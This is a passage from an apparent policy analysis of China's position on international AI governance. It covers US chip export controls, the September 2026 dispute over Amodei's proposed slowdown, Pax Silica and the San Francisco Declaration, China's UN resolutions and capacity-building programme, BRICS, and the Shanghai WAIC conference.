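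Better evidence for the charge is what poorer countries have received. The New Delhi declaration encouraged wider access to AI, but its endorsers promised no chips or computing power. Nine months later the United States, which had endorsed it, began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, among other places. Washington's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in China. The requirement gives the American government a say in how quickly those countries can build data centres, though it is not a ban. Its cause was rivalry between the United States and China, not a focus on frontier risk.

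China also has reasons to prefer talking about development. Its latest Five-Year Plan makes spreading AI through the economy a main strategy for growth, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Olcott, Leahy and colleagues reported in the Financial Times in September 2026 that the American debate was about losing control of future systems, while Chinese regulators concentrated on present problems such as hacking and the spread of politically sensitive content. One investor in two Chinese developers of large language models said safety hardly came up in investors' meetings.

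China is also concerned about frontier risk. The third edition of its AI safety governance framework, published in September 2026, covers autonomous agents, cybersecurity threats from frontier models and the possibility of AI systems that improve themselves. But Chinese practice is less developed than this list of risks suggests. Chinese law does not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. The article also cites Concordia, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, which found that only five of China's ten leading AI firms had reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026.

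### Chip controls and the safety argument

The charge that AI safety serves to contain China starts from American limits on the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which need large numbers of them to train and run frontier models. Once governments agree that frontier AI is dangerous, it becomes easier to argue that fewer countries should be able to build it, and to defend the chip restrictions, which began as a way to stay ahead of China, as a safety measure.

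Beijing fears that Washington could use concerns about AI safety and national security to justify new restrictions on Chinese developers, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Vedomosti's *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026). If so, Chinese officials have a reason to be careful about what they sign. A declaration that frontier models can cause catastrophic harm poses little risk to China, but an agreed danger threshold could give other governments grounds to act against a particular Chinese model.

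However, the United States has also eased some of its chip controls, which suggests that it is not set on denying China every useful chip. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy on some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) explains that officials would consider licence applications for these chips case by case, provided that certain security requirements were met.

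### The September 2026 dispute over slowing down

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of the most powerful models, arguing that their capabilities were growing faster than the means of controlling them. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* describes a three-step plan. In the first step, which Anthropic promised to take on its own, outside evaluators would get the same kind of permanent access as employees. The News International reports that Amodei also wrote that slowing down worldwide would "require cooperation with China".

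The essay attached conditions to that cooperation. In Amodei's view, the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. If it went further, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could overtake it and create a national security risk. He therefore wanted the United States and its allies to increase their lead, and he proposed several ways to do it:

- banning sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
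- stopping chip smuggling, and the remote use of computing power in overseas data centres
- acting against unauthorised "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's
- protecting the weights of American models, the numbers that make up a trained system, from theft

Amodei thought these steps could greatly extend the American lead within three to five years if governments carried them out well. His reasoning is consistent, since a bigger lead would give American companies more time to be careful. But China would have to accept a wider gap so that its competitors could slow down without falling behind.

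The foreign ministry answered two days later. The News International's English version has it warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder global AI governance. In the Chinese version, reported by Xinhua in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026), Guo objects to people who spread "threat narratives". The journalist's question had mentioned Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security, so Guo was probably objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat at least as much as to warnings about AI itself. The word "fearmongering" makes his answer sound more dismissive of AI risk than it was.

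The government's actions on the same day support this reading. Vedomosti reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, presented the updated safety framework on 14 September, with a warning that AI could make cyberattacks larger and more sophisticated. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

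State media were harsher. On 13 September, Global Times attacked the proposal as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China and objected to the many containment clauses it found in the essay. Two days later it accused Amodei of using the public interest and national security as a cover for commercial interests, chiefly protecting a technological monopoly. Anthropic does compete with Chinese developers and would gain from some of the limits he proposed, which is a good reason to examine those limits closely but does not show that his worry about control is insincere.

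Xiao Qian, a deputy dean of the AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, was disappointed for a different reason. Her institute had been taking part in informal talks with Americans on AI risk. She told Olcott and colleagues that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States on the risks of advanced AI, and that the essay made the room for cooperation seem smaller than they had expected. She said Amodei had made cooperation harder by linking the subject to national security. Her reaction is more telling than the Global Times commentary because she already wanted the cooperation Amodei said he wanted.

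Sun accepted that some of the measures could have proper grounds in security or intellectual property, but in his view they become competition policy if each is judged by whether it slows Chinese AI. By this standard, stopping the theft of model weights is a legitimate security measure, because a stolen model is dangerous whoever has it. A ban on chip sales designed to extend the American lead is competition policy, although a supporter could reply that the lead is what makes slowing AI development possible.

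Of the Chinese complaints about safety as a tool of containment, this is the best founded, because Amodei explicitly made one depend on the other. But he was speaking for a company. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported a slower pace, but OhmyNews notes that neither endorsed the measures against China. President Trump opposed slowing down. His position, as reported in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), was in essence "Whoever wins AI wins". The American government was thus pursuing the lead in AI without slowing down, and no AI summit had considered either the proposed slowdown or the measures against China.

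### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Two months later the American government took two steps that China objected to. The first involved Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains. It began with a declaration in December 2025. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by June 2026 it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, and 35 economies had signed a related statement on AI opportunity. Bean also lists criticisms that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

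Americans describe the purpose of Pax Silica in different ways. The State Department said at the outset that it was "not about isolating others", LatestLY reports. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) calls it a coalition to compete with China. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, presented it at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, as part of a plan to win the AI race and make American-led systems "the global default". The coalition could compete with China without trying to isolate it, but Chinese officials have little reason to find that distinction reassuring.

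On 15 November 2026 ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The full text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories committed themselves to protecting two things together:

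- Sensitive technologies, including the goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need. The test is whether "hostile actors" could gain a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, by acquiring them.
- Critical infrastructure, meaning the ports, transport, energy, communications and digital platforms that those supply chains depend on.

The State Department proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs for supply chains, and security and resilience. Most of this has little to do with AI safety as the Bletchley participants understood it. The signatories justified the declaration on grounds of economic security and did not mention loss of human control. They did not name China, though it seems to be the country they mainly had in mind. They used the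 term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration prefers for AI, and explained in a footnote that some participants mean artificial intelligence.

Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the agreement the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

Mao Ning gave China's reply on 16 November. Tseng, in The Epoch Times, quotes her as calling AI "a shared asset of humanity" and saying that nobody should be "forming exclusive groupings". In Chinese she used a stronger phrase, "closed, exclusive small circles", as Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) shows. "Small circles" is the ministry's standard expression for groups of states that exclude others. Mao was answering a question about whether the declaration would affect an upcoming meeting between Xi and Trump, and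 on that she said only that the two sides were in communication.

Her description fits the San Francisco Declaration much better than the AI summits. The declaration's ten signatories call themselves "aligned partners", while 90 countries signed the New Delhi text.

Even so, Britain, South Korea and India, which have all hosted an AI summit, signed in San Francisco, as did the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028. Of the six past and future hosts, only France and Switzerland did not sign. India had joined Pax Silica on the sidelines of its own summit in February. ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reports that Helberg praised the American ambassador on that occasion for bringing the two countries closer. This overlap does not show that the summits serve Pax Silica, but it helps explain why officials in Beijing might see a neutral-looking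 summit and an American coalition as the work of the same governments.

#### The chip rule

The other American step was a new export rule. Tseng and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates its release to 15 November, the day of the declaration, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and several news reports give 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November.

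The rule closes a gap in the earlier controls. Chinese companies needed an American licence to buy certain chips, but they could rent time on the same chips in another country's data centre. BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover such rentals, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. Now a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed, if a data centre later starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit.

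The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January, before Amodei called for action on it in his September essay.

Guo accused the United States on 17 November of "overstretching the concept of national security". In the Chinese version of his remarks, in etnet's *【ＡＩ】美擬限制中國遠程使用先進AI芯片，中國外交部斥長臂管轄* (2026), he also called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's term for applying American law outside the United States. The complaint about jurisdiction has some substance, because the rule reaches data centres that are neither American nor Chinese and interferes with ordinary business between their owners and Chinese customers.

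But Guo's complaint and the American justification were both about national security. BIS said it wanted to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US national security and foreign policy interests. The distinction between safety and security is easily lost in Chinese, where *anquan* means both. The rule and the San Francisco Declaration suggest that Washington does not need AI safety as a pretext, because it states openly that it wants to keep certain technology from rivals.

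The rule also fits poorly with the idea of a closed club that looks after its members. Washington evidently cared more about keeping chips from Chinese companies than about sparing its partners paperwork. Singapore signed the declaration and was later put on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates and Israel also signed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule imposes a licence requirement on the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some preapproved companies, and that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of its easier procedures.

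### What each explanation predicts

China's interest in leading global AI governance may also explain its behaviour, alongside its official complaints. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). A day later, the state newspaper Global Times wrote that the world was looking to China for answers (*Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China*, 2026). A government with these ambitions would have reason to criticise forums run by others even if they were fair.

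The four explanations make different predictions about what China would sign.

| Explanation | Prediction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| China objects to who writes the rules | It signs texts from meetings where it has a seat | Mostly holds, but it attended the Seoul ministers' session and did not join the statement |
| China objects to the agenda | It signs texts about development and avoids texts about frontier risk | Holds for Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but not for Bletchley |
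| China fears that others will use safety against it | It signs general warnings and avoids tests or thresholds that others could apply to its companies | Holds at all four summits |
| China wants to catch up and lead | It avoids limits on its own developers and promotes venues of its own | Holds at all four summits |

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the strongest evidence against the membership explanation. China had a seat and several developing countries signed, so exclusion cannot explain China's refusal. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, which is similar evidence against the agenda explanation. Both complaints may be sincere, but something else seems to determine whether China signs.

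Fear of containment and the wish to catch up are both consistent with the record, and we cannot distinguish between them from what China has signed. A government will avoid specific commitments if it expects others to use safety rules against it, or if it does not want to slow its companies down. A person familiar with the thinking of Chinese regulators told Olcott and colleagues that strict oversight would not serve the national interest at present, because China was still behind. That supports the wish to catch up as an explanation, though it comes from one unnamed source.

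The September dispute also does not show whether Beijing feared containment or only wanted to catch up. A country that is behind should normally welcome a pause by the leader, since it gives time to close the gap. But Amodei's conditions were meant to prevent that, so Beijing had reason to reject his plan in either case. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted by The News International, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

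A proposal that placed the same limits on China and the United States, without tighter chip controls, would better test China's objections. If China accepted it, fear of containment would look like the main obstacle, but if China refused, its complaints about American motives would look more like an excuse. Participants in the informal talks have suggested modest starting points, including shared methods for evaluating models and an early warning channel for dangerous AI behaviour. One of them took a proposal to the Trump administration, but Olcott and colleagues found no sign that it had gained support there.

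## China's route through the United Nations and BRICS

When Chinese officials object to a few states making the rules for AI, they usually propose that the United Nations make them instead. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei published his essay, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China had always supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). Since 2023 Beijing has put forward a policy statement, a General Assembly resolution, an informal group of supporting states and a training programme for developing countries.

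### Why the United Nations suits China

Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, and no host can exclude China. Most members are developing countries, and many of them care more about getting access to AI than about how Britain or the United States tests frontier models. A Chinese proposal for training and infrastructure therefore has a large and receptive audience.

At a meeting in New York in September 2024, foreign minister Wang Yi called for a mechanism within the UN in which every country would take part (Wang, 2024, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*). Without naming the United States, he warned that judging others only by one's own values would divide countries, and that AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony".

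Assembly resolutions also commit China to little, because they are recommendations and do not require Chinese developers to change anything. China can lead the drafting of a global text and gain standing as a rule-maker without letting a foreign institute examine a Chinese model.

A text that no UN member will oppose loses technical detail, because diplomats have to leave out whatever any member cannot accept. Even the Seoul agreement to work on severe-risk thresholds would have been much harder to reach among 193 governments. Equal votes also give no extra weight to the two countries whose companies build most frontier models, although any rule about such models would depend on both countries.

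### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a Beijing forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's UN ambassador then sent the text to the Secretary-General under several agenda items, ranging from sustainable development to biological weapons (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

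The initiative is a short list of principles, and China was its only author. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) covers four matters that recur in later Chinese proposals:

- **Safety.** Countries should set up a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk. Developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and keep them under human control. Governments should work together to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI.
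- **Sovereignty.** Anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey its laws. China opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems".
- **Access.** All countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. China wants developers to share the technology on open-source terms, and it opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold other countries back.
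- **Institutions.** Governments should discuss, within the UN, the creation of an international body to govern AI. Decisions should rest on consensus, and the approach should be gradual.

The safety section of the initiative recommends testing by level of risk. The Chinese government made this recommendation two weeks before its officials declined to join the Bletchley agreement on testing models, so it evidently had no objection to testing in principle. However, the initiative does not specify who would do the testing, and a government could follow the recommendation with a purely domestic system.

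The initiative's sovereignty provision protects governments more than individuals. A company that supplied a chatbot to an authoritarian state would have to follow that state's censorship laws, since the initiative makes no exception for laws that violate human rights. The initiative also calls for protecting privacy and avoiding discrimination, but it provides no way to enforce either against a government.

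### Two General Assembly resolutions

The United States brought a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly before China did. It and 54 other countries tabled the draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), on 11 March 2024. The General Assembly adopted the resolution ten days later without a vote, the usual way of recording consensus. By then more than 120 other states had backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

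China followed with a resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July, also without a vote. Member states held four rounds of consultations on it, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). Wang said it had 143 co-sponsors.

| Subject | American-led text, March 2024 | Chinese-led text, July 2024 |
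|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI that speeds up sustainable development | Closing the AI gap by helping developing countries build capacity |
| Testing | Evaluating and testing systems before release; reporting flaws and incidents afterwards | No provision |
| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights, with no call to stop using any system |
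| Privacy and data | Protection of personal data; trusted flows of data across borders | No provision |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or labels where feasible | No provision |
| Help for poorer countries | Funding, technical assistance, technology transfer on agreed terms | The same, plus joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and training courses |
| Business environment | Governments and companies should work together to make it fair and non-discriminatory | The international community should make it fair and non-discriminatory |
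| Role of the UN | Reaching global consensus on safe AI | Coordinating international development cooperation |
| Follow-up | Further discussion, including in wider UN reviews of digital policy | A report by the Secretary-General on the difficulties of developing countries |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

China was not among the first 55 sponsors of the American draft. This is weak evidence that it opposed the draft, because other states joined later and China did not force a vote. Countries also did not have to choose between the two powers. Zambia, for example, was one of the draft's first sponsors in March, and by September it was holding a meeting with China on capacity-building.

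The two resolutions describe trustworthy AI in nearly the same words, though the Chinese text leaves out the American definition's points that systems should preserve privacy, serve sustainable development and be responsible. Both cover bias, open-source software and training data in more languages. The American text also has a long paragraph on helping developing countries, with seven points on subjects such as digital infrastructure, computing resources and research funding, so the Chinese complaint that Western governments neglect development does not apply to this resolution.

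The largest difference is in how much governments are asked to do about risk. A single paragraph of the American version lists 17 kinds of measure, including pre-release testing, security safeguards and human oversight of automated decisions. The Chinese version refers to the "potential risks and challenges" of badly designed or misused AI but has no comparable list, partly because it covers a narrower subject. The Assembly also reaffirmed the American resolution in the Chinese text's opening paragraphs, so China had accepted the longer list in general terms, even if its own text added nothing to it.

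The resolution also omits several of China's favourite themes. It contains nothing on exclusive groups, coercive measures or a new international body for AI, and it refers repeatedly to countries' own "needs, policies and priorities" without using the word "sovereignty". These omissions probably made it easier for other governments, including American allies, to let the text pass.

Two passages may be milder versions of the same complaints. The Assembly noted with concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder the development of AI, and it called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Neither passage mentions export controls, though Chinese diplomats could quote either against American chip controls. The American resolution already contained the phrase about the business environment, so the United States gave up very little by accepting it again.

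Chinese officials want the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, yet the Chinese text supports a "central and coordinating role" for it only in development cooperation. In the American text, by contrast, the Assembly described the UN as uniquely able to help build global consensus on safe AI.

The two UN resolutions cover the risks that AI will discriminate, invade privacy and widen inequality. Neither deals with loss of human control or with AI that helps people build biological weapons, two of the main worries at Bletchley, and they contain very little on why governments had begun holding AI safety summits.

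### The Group of Friends and the capacity-building plan

At the September 2024 meeting, Wang proposed a "group of friends" to carry the Chinese resolution forward. The UN uses this term for an informal group of states that promote a common cause. Such a group can coordinate positions and keep a subject on the agenda, but it cannot adopt rules for anyone else.

China and Zambia lead the Group of Friends on International Cooperation. Their ambassadors, Fu Cong and Chola Milambo, chaired a meeting of more than 120 representatives at UN headquarters on 5 May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). The speakers included Chen Jiachang, the vice minister who had represented China in New Delhi three months earlier, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. Fu told the group that AI governance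 had to keep pace with the times (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). Gill's presence gave a Chinese project some UN recognition, although UN officials speak at many such events.

Wang also announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, with ten actions in five areas:

- AI and digital infrastructure
- the use of AI in industry, including joint research on models and open-source communities
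- training, through short and medium-term courses
- data, including language resources for AI
- safety, where China offered to share its policies and technical practice in testing, certifying and regulating AI

Only the training section of Wang's speech had a number and a deadline. He said China would hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. In the other areas, he said China was "ready to" cooperate, which does not commit it to any specific amount of computing power, data or money.

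The safety training could be the most useful part of the offer for governments that have no testing institute of their own. But a country that learned to certify AI from Chinese regulators might also adopt their categories of risk, including the control of political content. The training programme is therefore a way to influence other countries' rules as well as a form of aid. There is nothing improper about that, and Western governments also hope that others will copy their standards.

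### The Global AI Governance Action Plan and its successors

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI conference, which China hosts, issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan. People's Daily's *“人工智能应该是造福全人类的国际公共产品”* (2026) lists its six principles: AI should serve people, respect sovereignty, promote development, remain safe and controllable, benefit everyone fairly, and develop through open cooperation. The plan brought back sovereignty, which was absent from the General Assembly resolution a year earlier.

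People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that the plan had gathered broad international consensus. But the plan is weaker evidence of international agreement than either UN resolution, because a conference in Shanghai does not represent the UN's members. That September, during the annual General Assembly meetings, China added an "AI+" initiative, inviting countries to apply AI across their industries in ways that suit their own conditions.

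In July 2026, China's planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, and other departments jointly issued a further plan, on AI cooperation and development. Their involvement may matter more than the plan's wording, since the foreign ministry has no data centres to share. Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists eight areas of work: data, computing power, shared technology ecosystems, industrial uses, talent, standards, governance and ethics. The plan covers some practical matters that Wang had left vague, such as secure channels for moving data across borders and wider access to computing services.

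China's idea of sovereignty has also broadened since 2023. In the original initiative, it meant foreign suppliers should obey local laws and stay out of local politics. In October 2026, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry spoke of "digital sovereignty" and said every country had a right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). By this definition, a country that rents all its AI from abroad lacks capabilities it has a right to, even if its suppliers obey every local law.

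That message appeals to developing countries, but it also sets a demanding standard for China. A government that replaced American cloud services with Chinese ones would still depend on a foreign supplier. Open-source models solve part of this problem because a country can download one and run it on its own machines. But the country still needs the machines, electricity and people who can maintain the system.

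### What the programme has delivered

The government released a progress report on the capacity-building plan in October 2026 at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted the forum. Global Times' *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026) reports that nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and international organisations attended. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Guo described the progress report as a systematic review of two years of results, experience and "vivid cases". He gave no totals for people trained, money spent or projects finished when he presented it.

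China's statements establish that several events took place. The Chinese government and the UN Secretariat held the first workshop in Shanghai within two months of the July 2024 resolution, and Wang said nearly 40 countries took part. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* reports that another ran at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026 with representatives of 37 countries. Participants spent the week in discussions, site visits and exchanges.

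These courses fit the General Assembly resolution, which encourages countries to hold training courses, seminars and workshops. Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, told the September workshop that capacity-building should help developing countries acquire the underlying ability to develop AI on their own. A week in Beijing is a modest step towards that goal, because a short course can teach officials what to ask a supplier but can't give their country the engineers it would need to do without one.

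China's larger offers are still mostly promises. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi announced three, according to AzerNEWS's *China to offer 5,000 AI training opportunities to developing countries* (2026):

- 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years
- centres for applying AI, in partnership with six regional and political organisations
- help for 30 countries in using MAZU, a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather

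Mao Ning presented the Peking University workshop as a first step towards the 5,000 places, according to Legal Daily's *外交部介绍中方举办新一期人工智能能力建设研讨班情况* (2026). The target is 1,000 places a year, or about eight per country if they are spread evenly over the roughly 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, a UN bloc. That many trainees could make a real difference to a small regulator, but not to a country's supply of AI engineers.

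Global Times interviewed and named the director of a centre for the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic group that includes China and Russia, so at least one of the centres exists and has staff. Having a director does not show how many projects the centre has completed. The weather system may be the easiest promise to check, because other governments will know whether they received it and whether its warnings were accurate.

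Another weakness in the evidence of delivery is that the government running the programme also wrote the review of it. Participating countries could provide independent evidence by publishing what they received and what their officials did with the training. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, raised another standard at the Xiong'an forum. He praised China's focus on practical uses of AI but said any such model should keep data under local control and let communities share in the value it creates.

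The UN has not yet shown that it can pay for an alternative programme. In the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital policy, governments asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding for AI capacity-building. *Objective 5.9*, a UN online progress tracker, lists the resulting report on ways to raise money as submitted. The Chinese resolution had asked the Secretary-General to work "within existing resources". A state that pays for even modest courses can therefore become an important provider at little cost.

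### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact also commits governments to set up an independent international scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations. The panel advises on the technology and has no power over companies. On 1 July 2026, it published a preliminary report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Xinhua's *让人工智能成为造福全人类的国际公共产品* (2026) reports that the scientists saw huge potential benefits and urged countries to act soon to improve how they govern AI.

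The UN route can be slow. Governments took 21 months to get from the Compact to the panel's preliminary report, while the summit series had a first draft of its own scientific report about six months after Bletchley. The UN process arguably has a wider mandate, because UN members agreed to create the panel. That may make its findings harder for governments to dismiss as the work of one host country and its partners. But AI changes so fast that a delay of more than a year can leave a careful assessment describing models that developers have already replaced.

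China also gains from the panel because Xinhua can present Beijing's plans as an answer to independent scientists' call for better governance. The day before the 2026 Shanghai conference opened, the agency cited the report in an article on Chinese contributions to AI governance. The scientists' call was general enough that an American or European government could have used it in the same way.

Diplomats discuss governance in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for next year's AI summit, said there that AI governance must put people at its centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. China's 2023 initiative also welcomes companies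 and civic groups, but when Wang argued for the UN, he emphasised equal participation by countries.

Whether companies take part affects the quality of any rules. Private companies hold most of the knowledge about how frontier models behave, so a forum of diplomats alone would depend on what those companies chose to tell their governments. A forum in which companies had strong influence would have the expertise but would favour the few countries where they are based, and China says it wants to correct that imbalance.

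### The Security Council hears from the companies

The UN Security Council included some of those companies in a French-chaired meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026. Zhang's article, published in Global Times that day, cited Reuters as saying the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot would brief the Council. It also named three Western guests: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

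Altman and Amodei did speak, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Zhang's article shows only that DeepSeek and Moonshot were invited, because it described what was expected to happen. Even the invitation is notable, because it meant diplomats wanted to hear from Amodei and two of his Chinese competitors at the same meeting, eleven days after his essay.

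Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. It has 15 members, and China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a decision. China's support for equal votes has limits, since it holds a veto that nearly all developing countries lack. Because of their vetoes, neither China nor the United States has to fear that the Council will impose an AI rule on it.

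China has used the Council to warn about AI as well as to defend the right to develop it. At the Council's first debate on AI, in 2023, China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse". Chen Jing, a Chinese researcher whom Zhang interviewed, suggested shared systems under the UN for reporting vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes, with technical help from both China and Western countries. This is narrower than creating a new institution to govern AI and looks easier to achieve, because a country can report a security flaw without accepting anyone else's limits on its models.

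### BRICS and the smaller groupings

BRICS, a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, gives Beijing a smaller forum than the UN, without the United States or its main European allies. Xi promised to set up AI application centres with BRICS and five other organisations: the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and CELAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean states. Through these partners, China can offer AI services to most of the developing world without the agreement of all 193 UN members.

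BRICS members do not share a common position on AI. Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were among the first sponsors of the American resolution in March 2024, but Russia, India and China were not. India and the Emirates later signed the San Francisco Declaration, which China objected to. Russia, however, joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organization.

These divisions limit what China can expect from the group. Its members can all support cheaper access to AI and a larger voice for developing countries, because neither requires them to choose between Chinese and American suppliers. India and the United Arab Emirates would have much more to lose from a common position against American chip controls, because both want American technology.

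## The Shanghai conference and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has one vote among 193 at the United Nations, and some of its BRICS partners want American technology, but it always hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held every year in Shanghai. It proposed a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at the 2025 conference and launched it at the 2026 conference.

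### A trade fair with a meeting of governments

Much of WAIC is business. More than 1,100 companies took part between 17 and 20 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), and over 180 start-up projects looked for investors and partners. The city estimated intended purchases at about 20.36 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion), a quarter more than the year before. This figure mainly measures interest, since intended purchases may not become sales. The closing ceremony included agreements on 32 AI projects in Shanghai, with a total investment of more than 40.9 billion yuan ($6.05 billion).

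The diplomatic part of the conference is the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. In 2026, representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations attended the meeting, and 102 countries and organisations sent official representatives to the conference. Both figures count countries and organisations together, so the number of governments that attended can't be worked out from them. The conference also had nearly 160 forums, and 432 of its speakers came from abroad.

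This combination suits governments that want to obtain AI more than to discuss its dangers. In four days, a technology minister can hear the Chinese president speak, hold talks with Chinese officials and meet companies that sell data centres or software. China gets an audience for its proposals and customers for its industry at the same event, so the two aims are hard to separate.

As host of WAIC, China can also decide who attends. It keeps that power from year to year, while the summits pass it to each new host. The conference is therefore open to the same objection Chinese officials raise against the summits, that one country arranges a meeting on behalf of everyone else.

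China has raised the rank of its main speaker. Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote in 2025, and President Xi Jinping gave it in 2026. Caixin Global (2026), in a summary that it labels as AI-generated, describes what some of the other leaders came for:

- Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, offered to host a Central Asian office of WAICO and proposed a "digital bridge" with China.
- Hun Manet, the prime minister of Cambodia, asked for practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries.
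- Anutin Charnvirakul, the prime minister of Thailand, wanted AI to help fight online fraud and human trafficking. He welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders.

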